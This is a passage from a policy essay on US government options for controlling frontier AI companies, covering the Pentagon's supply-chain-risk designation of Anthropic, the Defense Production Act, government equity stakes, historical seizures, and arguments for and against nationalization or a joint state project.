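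Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority did not need to rely on the backdoor theory, because Anthropic trains each new model and could in principle supply updates. The majority also noted that Claude had refused government requests before, but those refusals are weak evidence of how it would behave in a war. In the incident the government cited most, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

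Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive or subversive, because the words next to it in the law are "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under the majority's reading, the government could, for example, exclude a software company for being able to cut off customers who don't pay, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every frontier model, including those of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

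The courts gave different answers about the definition because they applied different laws. Their answers on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin also reviewed the public orders of February 27, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics, while the appeals court considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law. But Lin thought the formal decision she reviewed was retaliation too, and it came out of the same negotiation.

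Joel Thayer defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief for the government in the other case. His point is strong because commanders cannot plan around a tool that might refuse an order or a supplier that might object during an operation. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from someone else, as Amodei had suggested. Thayer's argument is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's public order, under which a company that sells tires to the Army would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department. In court, government lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for non-military work,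 according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Anthropic has not won outright. The War on the Rocks essay that described the Pentagon's action as unlawful was right only about the California case. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that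 sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The exclusion remains in force.

The Pentagon's supply chain risk label for Anthropic applies contract by contract. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a company that uses Claude for Pentagon work may have to stop using it there, but can generally keep using it in unrelated business. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

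On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael repeated that the company was "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. His description does not match Lin's account, which records only two barred uses, or RedState's, which lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

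The exclusion gave the government limited power over Anthropic. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but it completed the largest IPO in history. CNBC reported that the military found it hard to stop using Claude and relied on it during the Iran war, after the talks had collapsed. By April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government could refuse to buy Claude, but it could not rewrite the model or take it from Anthropic. DuPont could not have set conditions on the use of Hanford's plutonium, because the plutonium belonged to the state.

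### Compulsory orders

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used it in January 2001 to make natural gas suppliers keep delivering to a California utility that the suppliers feared could not pay. In March 2020, President Donald Trump used it to have General Motors make ventilators, although the company was already preparing to do so. Anyone who willfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year.

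The law works best when the government wants a product that a company already sells. It could probably order a cloud company to give the Pentagon computing power ahead of commercial customers. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic would have been harder to carry out. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order if the customer will not accept its usual terms of sale or wants something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Officials would have replied that they wanted the same model and that a company cannot avoid the law by writing restrictions into its contracts. The government's position would have been weaker still if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, since it would have been demanding a new product. Hegseth never issued an order, so no court has settled the question.

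The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from industry. In 2023, Biden used that power to require AI companies to report their safety tests. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which gives legislators a regular chance to limit how presidents use it.

### Licenses, shares and joint projects

A licensing law would let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model until it met certain conditions. Congress has never passed one for AI, although Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency in May 2023. The government has come closest with export controls. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, shortly before companies had to comply.

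Free speech protections may limit a government's power to require licenses for AI. In 2000 a U.S. federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, in a case about export licenses for encryption software. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which no person writes and few people can read. A license requirement also would not restrict weights that a foreign developer has already published.

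The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had already set aside as subsidies for the company. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel without investing any money, in return for approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. That share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

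A stake like the government's in Intel would be much more expensive in a leading AI company. At the IPO price, 10% of Anthropic would cost $150 billion, and the founders could still outvote the government. A golden share would give officials more control for less money, but the company would have to agree to it. U.S. Steel agreed to one because it wanted something from the government. To get an AI company to agree, the government could offer power plants, federal land or faster permits.

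In a joint project, the government pays several companies to work together toward a goal it sets. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed Sematech to catch up with Japanese competitors, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. The companies shared manufacturing research but still competed to sell chips. Companies that cooperate this way risk breaking antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act gives them some protection if the government has approved their agreement. AI companies could use the same protection to coordinate a slowdown if officials agreed that national defense required one.

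### Seizing a company

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. The mills' own managers kept running them, now on the government's behalf.

The steel companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress and had neither. Justice Robert Jackson, in an opinion that later courts have relied on more, argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize factories to stop strikes.

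A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would face the same objection. The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Some older powers survive, including the president's power under the Selective Service Act of 1948 to place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. Congress wrote that law with factories in mind, and nobody knows whether a court would apply it to an AI laboratory.

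The *Youngstown* ruling and the Anthropic case both arose during a war, but the judges were much more deferential to the government in 2026. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of interfering in military supply, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The main difference between the cases is that Hegseth was deciding what the military would use, while Truman had taken private property. A president who used the Anthropic ruling to justify a seizure would be applying it well beyond what the court decided.

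Congress could authorize a seizure. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government ran them until March 1920. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their earnings before the takeover. The Fifth Amendment requires fair payment when the government takes private property, and for a public company that usually means its market value. Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion at early December prices, and OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion at its latest valuation. Buying both would cost about half the federal government's annual spending, not counting the computing contracts it would also take over.

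Even if a government took ownership of an AI company, it would own only the weights, offices and contracts. Unlike a railroad's tracks, the researchers could leave, and a competitor or a foreign government might hire them.

### Proposals for a state-led project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its main recommendations to Congress. It proposed multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give the project's supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Neither step would have given the government ownership of a model, so the proposal resembled the Pentagon's dealings with aircraft makers more than the Atomic Energy Commission's nuclear program.

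In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought officials would not leave superintelligence to a startup once they understood it. He imagined the leading laboratories and cloud companies more or less voluntarily joining a venture with the government, and the venture's core researchers moving to a secure site. He doubted that the government would literally nationalize the companies.

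By late 2026 the government had put the companies under a voluntary accord and an oversight task force, neither of which runs research. His deadline has not passed. The events of 2026 support his view that officials would come to treat AI companies as a matter of national security, but the Anthropic dispute ended with the government pushing a leading laboratory out of military work instead of drawing it into a government project.

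Aschenbrenner also proposed an allied partnership modelled on the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their atomic research. Close allies would develop superintelligence together and share some of its benefits with a wider group of countries. The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent, because it was secret and most members of Congress did not know of it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most cooperation with Britain. An AI partnership would need a treaty or a law to avoid a similar breakdown. In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat as a model instead. Intelsat was a US-led satellite consortium, founded in 1964 and jointly owned by many countries. Its members had votes and a published agreement, which Britain lacked in 1946.

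Other writers have considered merging the Western laboratories into a single project. Supporters think this would end the race between American companies and make it easier to protect model weights. Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against the idea in 2024. They were unsure that it would improve security, since a single project would attract more determined spies, and they thought it might make China race harder. They worried most that the head of a single project would have no domestic rival, whereas several companies with similar models would limit what each could do. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed safeguards for such a project, including an expert board that could block major steps, but these would restrain its leader only as long as the government respected the board.

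### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a federal AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in one platform for research on problems such as fusion, new materials and medicine. The department aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

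The department controls its own laboratories and computers, decides which data to share and with whom, and sets security rules for users of the platform, but it does not control frontier AI. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. These companies supply models, chips or computing power and continue to run their own businesses. The order does not let the department stop a company from training a model or decide when the company may release one. The order provides no money, so the program depends on what Congress appropriates.

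The Genesis Mission therefore gives the department about as much authority over frontier companies as any large customer has. For example, the department can ask OpenAI for a better model for its chemists, but OpenAI can decide whether the work is worth doing.

### The argument over nationalization

Some AI company leaders have entertained the idea of state control. In March 2026, soon after OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. He did not think nationalization was very likely on the current course. He gave up nothing by saying this and has continued to raise private money, so the remark is weak evidence of how he would respond to a real attempt at state control.

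In October 2026, national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in the news outlet Zeteo for nationalizing the AI companies. Supporters of public ownership can point to the Hugging Face attack, which resulted from a test that no official had approved, and to the executives' lack of a public mandate. A government would also have no investors to satisfy if it decided to stop work.

The difficulty with nationalization is which government would take over. In *Reign of Terror* (2021), Ackerman criticizes the surveillance and wars that followed the September 11 attacks. The agencies he criticizes would be among the first to use a nationalized model. If the state had owned Claude, Hegseth could have removed the ban on using it for mass surveillance with a memorandum, and there would have been no lawsuit.

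Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes nationalization. He has long argued for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they will cause serious harm. Under state ownership, the government would decide what anyone could build. The history of nuclear power gives his argument some support. Congress barred companies from owning reactors until 1954, and progress sped up after that, though with heavy public subsidies.

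Thierer's approach works best for harms that people can notice and correct. It is much less convincing for a model that could help start an epidemic, because the harm may be impossible to stop by the time it is clear. But rejecting his approach for the most dangerous models does not require public ownership. A licensing law could block a dangerous release at a fraction of the cost, and would leave the regulator free to criticize a product it did not own.

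### What a joint project would change

At least some researchers on a joint project would need security clearances, and the government would decide which results they could publish. The companies would probably keep a commercial business alongside the secret work, as Union Carbide did. Their staff would learn things from the secret work that competitors outside the project could not, an advantage the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors also had.

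In a classified government project, strategists could advise a director with the power to order every participating laboratory to adopt a security measure. They have no such official client today, but they would depend on this one for access. METR can now publish its disagreements with Anthropic, but under such a project it would need the government's permission. An adviser who lost a clearance, as Oppenheimer did, would get little help from the courts. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and courts have generally refused to review the merits of such decisions themselves.

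Victims of an accident would be worse off in some ways. The Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that people usually cannot sue a military contractor over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. The case concerned a Marine who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. An AI company in a joint project could raise this defense, though it might have trouble showing that anyone had written precise specifications for a model. The government could claim the immunity that defeated the *Allen* plaintiffs, so victims might get nothing from either the company or the government.

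A 1958 law lets the government indemnify defense contractors against unusually hazardous risks, much as it indemnified DuPont. Indemnifying an AI company this way would help victims, but it would also remove the company's own reason to be careful unless the contract made the company pay part of the cost.

### What state ownership would change

If the US government nationalized an AI company, state secrecy would replace corporate secrecy. Ordinary records would become easier to obtain, because the Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies and not to companies. But officials would probably classify the most important records, including safety tests, and the Act exempts classified information. Independent researchers could still test a public version of the model if the government offered one.

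If the government had full authority over the American AI laboratories, advisers would have only one client and nowhere else to go if it rejected them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and criticized it in public. A government employee who left and revealed classified material in public criticism could go to prison, and would have no competing laboratory to join.

The state would also be regulating itself, which worked badly at the nuclear weapons plants. For years the Department of Energy claimed that federal hazardous waste law did not apply to its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, until a court ruled in 1984 that it did. In June 1989 the FBI had to raid Rocky Flats, the department's plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, to find out what was happening there. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. An agency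 that built frontier AI in secret could hide a dangerous test in the same way, and its officials would have the same motive, because an accident would embarrass the people responsible for preventing it.

Voters could remove the president in charge, but the fallout cases suggest that elections are a slow remedy for a harm the public does not know about. The state could also compensate people for far more harm than a company could, if it were willing to.

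Congress could reduce these faults when writing the law to take over the companies. The law could waive the government's immunity from lawsuits over AI accidents, let an outside agency license the most dangerous training runs, and protect employees who report problems to Congress, none of which the 1946 Atomic Energy Act did.
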